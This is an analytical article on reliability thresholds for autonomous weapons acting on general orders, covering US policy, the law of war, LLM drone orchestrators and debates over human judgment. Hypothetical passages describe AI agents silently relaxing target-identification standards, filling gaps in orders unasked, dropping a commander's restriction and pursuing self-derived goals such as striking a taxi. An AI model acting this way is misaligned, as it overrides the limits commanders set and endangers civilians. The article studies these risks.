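# Reliability thresholds for autonomous engagement decisions under general military orders

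## Orders, engagement decisions and the meaning of reliability

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades in narrow roles, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Developers are now working on systems that could take on the kind of mission a soldier receives as a spoken or written order. How much such a system has to decide depends on the order. A commander can supply exact coordinates, which fixes the target before launch, or give a general order, which states a result and some limits but leaves the choice of target, means or timing to the soldier or system carrying it out. For example, a soldier or system given the general order "Find and destroy the blue truck near the airfield" still has to work out which vehicle the commander meant, whether anyone is standing next to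 it, and whether to fire now or wait.

A reliability threshold is the lowest reliability at which those responsible would accept a given use of a weapon. To set one for the blue truck, they would first have to agree on what the order requires, which decision the machine takes over, and what counts as an error.

### How orders pass down

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an instruction on the use of AI by American defence and intelligence agencies, defines the chain of command as the succession of designated individuals through whom authority, direction and control flow toward a lawful objective. Since this definition includes only people, a weapon may receive an order but is not part of the chain, and authority over its use stays with the people above it.

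The US Army sets out how to command in its manual ADP 6-0. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the Army notice that introduced the current edition, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated ..." over the forces given to that commander, to accomplish a mission. The Army's preferred approach is mission command, which "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

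War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, printed that definition beside its 2012 predecessor, under which the commander used mission orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The older wording is more useful to an outsider because it names mission orders and the commander's intent. A mission order tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves most of the method to them. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, and it guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It also limits them. According to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, the higher command's intent sets the guardrails within which subordinates solve problems for themselves.

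Suppose the order about the blue truck is meant to stop the enemy from moving missiles off the airfield before dawn. A sergeant needs to know this, and not just the words "blue truck", to act sensibly or even know what to ask if the missiles are on a green truck or the blue one is already burnt out.

Armies accept the risks of general orders because the subordinate is usually closer to events. *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the doctrine from The Lightning Press, says that junior leaders often understand a battle better than their superiors do, and respond better to threats and brief opportunities if they may decide for themselves. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may be blocked, or fuel may run down faster than planned. An order that tried to foresee all of this would be long, would arrive late and would still be incomplete.

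The phrase "appropriate to the situation" leaves the commander to judge how much freedom to grant. A general order to a human subordinate can be short because the subordinate already knows much of what it leaves out. A sergeant, for example, has trained under the same rules, knows roughly what the commander would find appalling, and can recognise a school bus. A machine given the same order needs another source for this knowledge.

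### From order to strike

Carrying out the order takes five steps: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. American targeting doctrine divides the same process into more steps. In the blue truck example, a drone searches the area around the airfield and picks out vehicles. The drone, or a person watching its video, identifies one of them as the truck in the order. The decision to attack comes next. The weapon then flies to the truck and explodes, and afterwards someone checks whether the truck is out of action and what else the explosion damaged.

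The third step is the engagement decision, which is whether to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular moment. It includes decisions to hold fire or break off. It depends heavily on the second step, since a decision to fire on a wrongly identified truck is wrong however carefully anyone weighed it. The engagement decision doesn't always end at launch. For example, if a cyclist stops beside the truck while the weapon can still turn away, someone or something must decide whether to continue the attack.

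American policy treats stopping in much the same way. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from its operator.

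### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for that operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

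Target selection therefore separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The Department of Defense defines it as the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself during the final approach. Under US policy, a machine may choose when to fire without counting as autonomous, even though the timing can affect whether a bystander is killed.

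A specific target group has to be a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who names only a class, such as "any tank of this model", has not selected a target. If an operator has seen the blue truck on a screen and marked it, a missile that then homes in on it is semi-autonomous. If the operator has only described the truck, and a drone must find the vehicle that fits the description and attack it without checking with the operator again, the drone selects the target and is an autonomous weapon on the most natural reading of the glossary. The words "the blue truck" do not by themselves identify a particular vehicle, and there may be several near a working airfield, though a lawyer might argue that the operator has selected the target if there is only one blue truck for miles around.

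Other governments need not accept any of this. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a 2020 Air University article, compared the definitions that states had put forward and found that the American one, from 2012, was the most common.

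The American definition may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. No revised text had appeared publicly a month after the early September deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the reference. One proposal for the revision comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that drones and munitions are no longer the only things that should be called weapons, because software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike now performs the functions that used to define a weapon. This matters for general orders because the directive covers only weapon systems, and a program on a distant server that sends target lists to a dozen drones might not appear to be one.

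Writers also disagree about how to describe the human role. Popular accounts speak of people "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues for dropping these phrases because they suggest that someone continuously supervises each shot, which is not true even of ordinary weapons such as an artillery shell in flight. On this view, people exercise judgment mainly when they authorise force before deployment. This describes a shell aimed at coordinates well, but it fits a general order less well because the person who authorises the force does not yet know which object it will hit.

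### Fixed signatures and learned models

The autonomous weapons that have been in service longest detect a fixed signature, a physical property that engineers explicitly specified in advance. An anti-radar missile homes in on a certain kind of radio emission. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as a last defence, uses radar to pick out objects approaching the ship at high speed. Both weapons apply a rule to a measurement without representing what a radar station or a missile is.

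Someone who knows the rule such a weapon follows can usually explain its mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* followed its rule and fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds struck the *Missouri*. The remedy was to change the circumstances in which crews let the gun follow that rule.

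No comparable rule exists for "the blue truck near the airfield". Trucks vary in shape, blue looks grey at dusk, and "near" depends on what the commander was worried about. Systems that might carry out such an order rely on large AI models, which are programs with millions or billions of numerical settings. A computer adjusts these settings over vast numbers of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Some of these models handle both images and ordinary language, so an operator can describe a target in words that no engineer planned for. Language models can also serve as orchestrators, which divide an order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. These models make the systems much more flexible, but nobody can read the rule out of the settings, and a model that recognises a thousand trucks correctly may fail on the next one for reasons its makers cannot reconstruct.

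### Reliability and the two kinds of error

The White House defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers measure it as the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A commander cannot interpret a figure of 99 per cent without knowing what the weapon had to do, in what weather, against which enemy countermeasures, and over what time or number of uses.

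The same memorandum defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. A recognition system might be very reliable over dry farmland in daylight but lack robustness because it loses most of that reliability in snow.

For a weapon, to "perform as required" means to strike what the order covers and the law permits, and nothing else. It can fail by not striking such a target or by striking something else.

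| | The law permits an attack and the order covers the target | The law forbids an attack, or the order does not cover the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon strikes** | Correct engagement | Wrong engagement |
| **The weapon holds fire** | Missed engagement | Correct restraint |

Destroying a farmer's blue truck is a wrong engagement. So is destroying an enemy fuel lorry that the drone could lawfully attack but that the commander wanted intact. If the right truck drives away while the drone circles, that is a missed engagement.

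The Department of Defense uses the related term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and for unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The term overlaps largely, but not completely, with "wrong engagement". If a commander deliberately orders an attack on a civilian vehicle and the weapon carries it out, the engagement is wrong but not unintended.

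In its glossary, the department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and expressly excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Wrong engagements and failures to engage therefore both count as errors, and with a given sensor and model, reducing one usually increases the other.

In a simple example with invented numbers, the recognition software scores every vehicle on how well it matches the order, and the weapon fires at any vehicle that scores above a threshold. Over many sightings, from different angles and in different light, the right truck scores 2 on average and other vehicles score 0. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The results depend on where someone sets the threshold.

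| Firing score | Chance of missing the right truck | Chance of striking another vehicle, for each one examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% |

None of the rows gives a good result, and a commander who wants almost no wrong engagements has to let the truck escape five times out of six. Better information, from a sharper camera, a better model or a second look from another side, would reduce both errors. If it raised the average score of the right truck from 2 to 4, a firing score of 2 would bring both errors down to 2.3 per cent. But a second look takes time and fuel and exposes the drone, and at some point no more information is available. Someone then has to choose between the harm of a wrong engagement and the harm of letting the right truck escape, which is not an engineering decision.

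Predictability, the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do in a particular situation, differs from reliability. The Phalanx on the *Jarrett* was unreliable in those circumstances but predictable, since anyone who knew its rule could have said that it might fire at chaff. A large model can be reliable but unpredictable if it chooses correctly 99 times in 100 and nobody can tell in advance which case it will get wrong.

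A commander can work around a foreseeable fault, for example by keeping the weapon away from places with chaff. If faults are scattered and unexplained, the commander can only accept the overall failure rate or not use the weapon. The White House memorandum defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not predictability. Directive 3000.09 comes closer to covering predictability, because it requires weapons to "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.

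### What the law of war asks of a strike

The meaning of "may lawfully attack" depends on three rules, which the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the rules in broad terms as binding on all states.

The first rule is distinction, which allows an attacker to aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Whether a truck qualifies depends much more on what it is for and what people are doing with it than on its make, and its colour is irrelevant. Both its purpose and its use can change within an hour.

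Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one, and must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. The American government long disputed that it was bound by this presumption. In 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. Neither the protocol nor the manual sets a numerical threshold for doubt.

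Proportionality applies even when the target is a legitimate one. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians and civilian property that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the blue truck carries missiles and stands alone on the perimeter road, an attack on it is unlikely to cause excessive civilian harm. If the same truck stands at a petrol station beside a full bus, attacking it may be unlawful until it moves. If so, a strike at that moment would be a wrong engagement even though the weapon had identified its target correctly.

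The precautions an attacker must take include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing to reduce harm to civilians, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to call off an attack is the legal reason for treating breaking off as part of the engagement decision.

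The law judges people by what they reasonably knew at the time, so a wrong engagement is not always a violation. A commander who destroys the farmer's truck and kills him after an honest and careful check may have broken no rule. The duties fall on people. Under Directive 3000.09, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon with autonomous functions must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander who sends a drone after the blue truck with a general order has to judge before launch whether the drone can be trusted to detect the bus.

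## What a machine must decide when the order is general

How much a commander has to trust a weapon depends largely on the wording of the order. Suppose that friendly forces hold the airfield and that the blue truck carries rockets that could hit the aircraft parked there. The commander could bring about its destruction with at least five different orders:

- "Strike these coordinates."
- "Strike the truck I have marked on the screen."
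- "Destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield."
- "Destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector."
- "Keep the airfield safe."

All five can end with the same drone hitting the same truck. They differ in what the commander decides before launch and what is left for the machine to decide. "Machine" here means the weapon and any software that directs it.

### Five orders for the same strike

The table lists what the machine must decide on its own if the commander adds nothing to the wording of the order and the machine cannot contact anyone after launch.

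| | "Strike these coordinates" | "Strike the truck I have marked" | "Destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" | "Destroy any enemy vehicle in this sector" | "Keep the airfield safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is meant? | Nothing | Whether it is still following the marked truck | Which vehicle fits the description | Which vehicles belong to the enemy | What threatens the airfield |
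| Is it a lawful target? | Nothing | Whether anything has changed since the operator marked it | Whether this is the truck that the commander judged lawful | The status of every vehicle | The status of every person and object it might attack |
| Are civilians near? | Nothing | Whether anyone has come close since launch | The whole question | The whole question, before each strike | The whole question, before each strike |
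| When to strike? | Nothing | The last seconds, at most | The moment of attack | The moment and sequence of attacks | Whether to attack at all, and when |
| With what? | Nothing | Nothing | Which drone, if there are several | Which drone for which vehicle | Which means, including harmless ones |
| When to stop? | Nothing | Whether to break off if it loses the truck | When to give up the search or break off | How many strikes are enough | When the airfield is safe |

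A weapon that flies to fixed coordinates makes no engagement decision. Whoever chose the coordinates has already judged what is there and who might be nearby. If the target is a truck in a lay-by, the weapon cannot mistake a tractor for it, but it also cannot detect that the truck has left and a family has stopped there.

A weapon assigned to a marked truck can follow it if it drives away, but needs a little freedom to make decisions. It has to stay with the right vehicle when the truck passes behind a hangar, and near the end of the flight it may have to judge whether to continue because nobody else can. The Pentagon is buying drones with this ability in large numbers. According to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), it has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies, a Californian start-up. The company claims its Archer AI drone can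 "fly itself to an operator-selected target" where jamming prevents communication.

"The blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" is a less exact description than coordinates. If the runway is 3 km long and runs from west to east, a point 500 m east of its midpoint is on the tarmac, while a point 500 m east of its eastern end is 1.5 km further on, probably outside the fence. A sergeant who found two blue trucks, or none, would radio back, but a drone without a link has to choose a truck, widen the search or give up, and its developers decide in advance which it does. The commander's judgment that a particular truck is a lawful target helps only if the drone finds that truck.

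A commander who orders attacks on "any enemy vehicle in this sector" has not judged any particular vehicle. The machine has to work out whether each one belongs to the enemy and whether the law permits attacking it. The law normally forbids attacking an enemy ambulance, for example. The order also doesn't limit the number of strikes, so a commander who only wanted the rocket truck destroyed may learn afterwards that the drones also destroyed six supply lorries. If the lorries were lawful targets and no civilians were close, none of those strikes was a wrong engagement, because the order covered them all.

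The order "Keep the airfield safe" specifies neither a threat nor a response, so the machine has to predict what might harm the airfield and choose what to do about it. Some responses hurt nobody, such as watching the road or blocking it with a ground vehicle. A truck beyond the fence may be a threat only because of what its crew intends to do next, which a camera cannot record.

The wording of an order also affects whether anyone can recognise an error. If the order was to strike certain coordinates, a map is enough to check whether the weapon hit them. But two officers could disagree in good faith about whether "keep the airfield safe" covered a strike on a truck that had stood outside the fence all week. A reliability threshold requires a count of errors, so for the most general orders somebody has to write down beforehand which strikes would be errors.

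A commander can give a machine a general task without giving it general permission to use force. Under the order "Keep the airfield safe, and ask me before you fire", the machine arranges the patrols, but a person decides whether to engage. Strachan, in *Team Players*, an article from the maritime trade press, imagines a watch officer who sends three underwater vehicles to inspect an intruder and report. He recognises the silhouette in their images, consults an automated identification that gives a 98 per cent match, and only then orders the strike. The scene depends on fibre-optic, laser and acoustic links all working. If they failed, the mission would have to stop unless the officer had given advance permission to fire.

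### How an orchestrator turns words into tasks

An order to strike coordinates can go straight to a weapon. A more general order to several vehicles needs an orchestrator, the software that turns it into tasks. For the blue truck, the process might run as follows:

1. The commander speaks the order, and speech-recognition software turns it into text.
2. A language model interprets the text and writes a structured task, for example to destroy one blue truck near a certain point on the map.
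3. The model makes a plan, such as a search along the perimeter road, a second look at any match from another angle, and an attack by one armed drone.
4. The orchestrator sends each vehicle its part of the plan.
5. Software on each drone compares the camera images with the description of the truck.
6. If a vehicle matches and the limits in the task allow an attack, a drone strikes it.
7. The drones send back images, and the orchestrator estimates whether the truck is out of action. If it is not, the orchestrator makes a new plan.

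Much of the delegation happens when the model interprets the order. The commander gave no search radius, deadline or instruction about bystanders, yet a drone cannot search without a boundary. Suppose the model fills in a radius of 300 m. If the right truck is 350 m from the chosen point, the search will miss it, and a farmer's blue truck at 250 m may be the only match. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, while robots need precise and unambiguous tasks. An officer who later watches the video of the strike could not tell that the software chose the radius.

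In February 2026, the American defence company Scout AI demonstrated an orchestrator with several layers, in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters directed models with about 10 billion. Larger models are usually better at interpreting language and planning, while smaller ones need less computing power and are easier to fit on a vehicle. Outside experts have cautioned against treating such demonstrations as evidence of reliability in combat.

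In a layered system, the division of labour matters even if every part works. The model that interprets the order may have no access to the camera images, and the model that processes those images may receive only a few lines of instruction. If those lines leave out the commander's concern for civilians, the drone may treat a bus beside the truck as background.

Language models can also pass assumptions to one another. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes how such a system might combine data from different sensors. One model writes a short description of the situation, such as "tracking trucks in an off-grid area", and other parts of the software use it as context. If radar then gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, the software infers that both measured the same truck from different angles and with different delays,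 and it reports one vehicle. Older software would need a hand-written rule for each pair of sensors. The new method is more flexible, but a mistake in the first description can affect every later step, and errors at those steps add to it.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

The American military wants orchestrators that ordinary soldiers and sailors can use. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a contest for such software with up to $100 million in prizes. It is working with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Special Operations Command runs. According to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the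 warfare group, wanted people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which would make them general orders.

The published sample commands are more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which puts five craft into a diagonal formation. Strachan quotes a command to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres while avoiding radar. Neither involves an attack. Another command in the Breaking Defense article tells the craft to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow this command, the software needs some way to tell a threat from a fishing boat, the kind of judgment that "keep the airfield safe" requires. The command also doesn't specify what the craft should do if a threat crosses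 the line.

The software has to keep working when its links to people fail. According to Breaking Defense, the guidance for companies calls for an orchestrator that can "function effectively under intermittent connectivity" and may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. It must also give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Donovan said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

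A developer probably cannot meet all of these demands at once. A good display can show the operator that six drones are out of contact, but not what they are doing. Someone must therefore decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact carries on, waits or returns. If its order is to destroy any enemy vehicle in a sector, carrying on means making engagement decisions alone. NextGen Defense reports that the swarms must operate within clearly defined constraints set by the operator. While communications are down, those constraints would be the operator's only influence on what the drones attack.

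The contest runs in increasingly hard rounds, and a company that fails one drops out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), the first phase covers only software, and live vehicles come later. The last stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". The Pentagon has not publicly explained these phrases in detail, but they suggest that the finished software should play some part in an attack from beginning to end.

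Organisers planned for the competition to last about six months. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, citing Bloomberg, lists SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI among the competitors. On 19 November the department announced progress without naming a winner, and it promised to publish the results once the contest is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each reduced the operator's workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle. A lighter workload is ambiguous evidence because it may come from a better interface or from software that makes more of the decisions.

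Descriptions of a test can easily obscure whether a person or the machine chose the target, as a related Pentagon experiment shows. On 8 January 2026, in the first test of the Swarm Forge programme, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

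The two accounts are compatible if "identify" means that the leader drone located tanks the operator had already picked. In that case, the operator chose the targets and the software set where and when each drone went, as with an order to hit three marked trucks. If the drone picked out the tanks itself, the experiment was much closer to an order to hit "any enemy vehicle in this sector". Footage of three tanks exploding would look the same in either case.

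### How judgment can move from the commander to the software

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that what she calls LLM-based agents take over judgment even if a person stays formally in charge. In these systems, a large language model plans, uses tools, checks the results and repeats the cycle until it reaches a goal. Her argument covers their use in combining battlefield data and managing the battle, not autonomous weapons in general. She attributes this takeover to four features that also make the agents useful.

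An agent can take initiative by deciding when to ask a person for input, whereas conventional software asks at points its designers fixed in advance. In one of her examples, an agent has a record of an earlier case in which shade from trees changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it can send another sensor or proceed with less confidence than usual. In the case of the blue truck, the agent could accept a grey-looking vehicle under trees as a match without telling anyone that it had relaxed the standard.

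An agent also interprets information. It can compare a drone's video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel, and treat the mismatch as a clue. A commander could even tell it that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which one. Davidovic worries that the agent's reasoning is opaque, which makes it harder for the user to form a justified belief and for anyone to assign responsibility later.

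An agent pursues goals, so it breaks a broad instruction into smaller aims and rearranges them as events unfold. For example, an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might derive aims such as surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. If a new radar track appears, the agent can change the priority of these aims without waiting for a person. The weapon therefore acts only on the agent's interpretation of the commander's intent.

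An agent's memory changes with use. It might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. The agent can therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who may be unable to tell whether it used relevant information or made a mistake. This also complicates testing, because the agent in battle may have memories that the tested agent lacked.

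Davidovic accepts that people disagree about whether human judgment should achieve safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. As a minimum that she thinks would suit all of these views, she proposes that human judgment must form part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome occurred. The five orders show how this would work. If someone asks why the weapon hit a certain truck, "because the operator marked it" is a good answer. After the order "keep the airfield safe", the answer is more likely to be "because the software classed it as a threat", and the commander's only part in the explanation is having wanted the airfield kept safe.

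Davidovic answers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they develop and test the system, and that international proposals count this as a form of control. She agrees that nobody needs to decide every step, but thinks that judgment can be too far from the outcome to explain it. If the agent has formed its own intermediate aims and changed them based on its memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's explain a particular strike.

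Critics could also object that people monitor the agents while they run. Davidovic takes this objection more seriously, but replies that the agents process too much data too quickly for people to follow, so any monitor would have to be another AI system. People would then be judging whether the monitor works properly, not whether the truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

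The remaining objection is that a person often makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's account of the evidence. The police officer says that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but doesn't mention a video that confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful prosecution. Similarly, a military officer who approves a strike based on evidence that an agent selected may contribute little to the choice.

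The comparison is persuasive about the power of whoever selects the evidence. It proves less about machines in particular, since commanders have always relied on staff to filter reports. The difference must be that a staff officer is a person, whose judgment can be part of the explanation and whom others can question and hold responsible.

Davidovic's diagnosis is also in some tension with her remedies. She writes that the language model would have to interpret even explicit rules about when to consult a person. Yet she later recommends building parts of the orchestrator that no language model interprets. If engineers can do this, for example with a hard limit that blocks every attack outside a boundary, the loss of human judgment depends partly on design. Such a limit works much less well for "do not endanger civilians" than for a boundary on a map, because somebody or something has to interpret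 that instruction each time.

Her argument rests on how these agents work, not on measurements of them. She says there is no public evidence that her main example, the defence company Anduril's battle-management software Lattice, has a language model at its centre. She also does not claim that agents would choose worse than people, and suggests that they may be better at deciding which sensor to use next. An agent could therefore meet a demanding reliability threshold and still fail her minimum for human judgment, so a military that wanted both would need two separate tests.

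### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the demand for control is itself the problem. "Meaningful human control" was for years a common phrase for what people should retain over autonomous weapons, though the United Nations expert group on such weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues argue that the older idea assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They expect the human role to move from controlling to commanding as machines become more capable, and propose "meaningful human command" as the better standard.

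The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Under the cited Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by making decisions and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates implement orders. The proposal draws on mission command, in which leaders state their intent and set a risk threshold.

A strong argument for this view is that armies already give soldiers a great deal of discretion. A commander who tells a platoon to keep the airfield safe does not choose each target either. If the platoon fires at the wrong truck, the main reason is what the platoon leader saw and decided. Few people would conclude that commanders should stop giving general orders.

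But delegation to a platoon leader moves judgment from one person to another. The platoon leader has a legal duty to hold fire in certain circumstances, can refuse an unlawful order and can face trial afterwards. None of this applies to an orchestrator. Accountability would have to rest entirely with the people around it, and Davidovic argues that they may have had little to do with the particular strike.

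Trust in a machine is also harder to justify. The Australian doctrine ties mutual trust to competence in an assigned task. A commander has usually watched a platoon leader train, and can assume that someone who handles a checkpoint sensibly will also cope at a road junction. The commander cannot assume this of a learned model, and so needs evidence of its competence in each setting where it will be used. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that all of mission command carries over to machines. They rate several of its principles "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the context.

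The proposal makes reliability more important, because if a commander sets a risk threshold and leaves the rest to subordinates, someone has to know whether a machine subordinate stays below it. Commanders rely on experience and reputation to judge a human platoon, but for software they need a reliability figure and some reason to believe it.

### Where translating becomes targeting

Companies that supply language models may hope to stay out of this dispute by limiting what their software does. A Bloomberg reporter's story in the Los Angeles Times cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions for drones in the orchestrator contest. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not made its own bid and that two partners had chosen to include its open-source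 model.

The reported documents leave some doubt about where the model would sit. One bid, from Applied Intuition with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI as partners, assigned the orchestration software that controls the drones to Noda AI. But a graphic in the same document put OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, in a section titled "Orchestrator".

What the software has to add to the order matters more than labels. If an officer who can't see the battlefield can confirm that the software's output is right just by comparing it with the wording of the order, the software has only translated the order.

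One of the Pentagon's examples, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are uncrewed boats), easily passes this test. So does an order to strike specific coordinates. Even with no authority over targets, the software can still send a weapon to the wrong place if it mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty". But that would be an error in copying a person's decision, and reading the coordinates back could expose it. The marked truck is similar, as long as the output contains the mark's identifying number. If the operator says "hit that one" and there are two marks on the screen, the software has to work out which one the operator meant.

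The distinction between translating an order and helping to choose the target becomes doubtful with a description such as "the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield". If the model's output only restates the description in a standard format, the model has translated, and the drones' recognition software chooses the target. If the output also contains a search radius, a range of acceptable colours or a rule for handling two matches, the officer can no longer confirm the output from the words alone, and the model has helped to determine which vehicles the drones may attack. Drones need this information, so the claim that a model only translates is credible here only if people or other software supply it.

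When the order is to attack "any enemy vehicle in this sector", whether the model makes a targeting choice depends on who defines "enemy vehicle". If officers have approved a list of vehicle types and markings, the model can attach that list to the task. If the model supplies the definition, it makes a targeting choice that applies to every vehicle in the sector. An order to "keep the airfield safe" contains no target, so any software output that singles out a particular truck is a new decision, not a translation of the order.

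The reported limit on OpenAI's role therefore fits the movement commands that the Pentagon has published, but becomes harder to maintain as the contest approaches "launch to termination". Several people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate and should not control the drones' behaviour. That would restrict the orders as well as the software. Strachan's recommendation would also restrict both, because he wants any delegation of authority to be clearly stated, constrained and reversible, not inferred by the software. A commander who followed it could still say "keep the airfield safe", but would have to add what the drones may attack, where, until when and how to call them back.

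## How errors arise and add up between order and strike

A commander who spells out every limit still depends on the machine to apply those limits through to the strike, and the order passes through many people or programs on the way. In Scout AI's demonstration, as TechSpot describes it, the smaller models ran on a ground vehicle and on drones, and each issued its own commands to the driving or flight software beneath it. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, and the software cleared one drone to detonate its charge at an unarmed truck. An error could have entered at any of these handovers.

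### What can go wrong at each step

The table traces the order to destroy the blue truck, to which the commander has added a ban on strikes within 200 m of a clinic.

| Step | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the order | The software mishears or misreads it | "Blue truck" becomes "two trucks" |
| Planning | The software drops a limit or fills a gap wrongly | The tasks it sends to the drones do not mention the clinic |
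| Finding | The drones overlook the right truck | It is under a camouflage net |
| Identifying | A drone takes another object for the one meant | A farmer's truck matches the description |
| Deciding | The machine misses a change in the situation | The crew has unloaded the rockets, and the truck now carries wounded civilians |
| Striking | The drone fails to break off | A bus stops beside the truck ten seconds before impact |
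| Assessing | The software misjudges the result | Smoke hides the wreck, so it sends a second drone, which arrives with the rescuers |

Many of these errors can cause either a missed or a wrong engagement. If the software mistranscribes an order as "two trucks", it may send the drones to an empty field or to a road full of civilian trucks.

A dropped limit is especially hard to notice. Suppose the orchestrator's first plan includes the clinic restriction. The truck then moves, and the orchestrator makes a new plan from a short summary of the old one. If the summary mentions the truck but not the clinic, every drone can follow its instructions correctly and still make a strike the commander had forbidden.

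### Errors of perception and errors of interpretation

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) offers a helpful way to sort these errors. This testing guide from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, distinguishes decisions about goals ("I should search the perimeter road"), about the situation ("this is the blue truck") and about the next action ("approach from the north"). By its definition, even a landmine has some autonomy, because it determines whether a target is present.

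An error of perception is a false description of what is there, such as mistaking the farmer's truck for the rocket truck. In an error of interpretation, the machine describes the scene correctly but pursues a goal the commander did not want. Suppose the order is "keep the airfield safe", and the orchestrator derives the goal of removing any vehicle that stops beside the fence. A drone then correctly recognises a taxi stopped there and destroys it.

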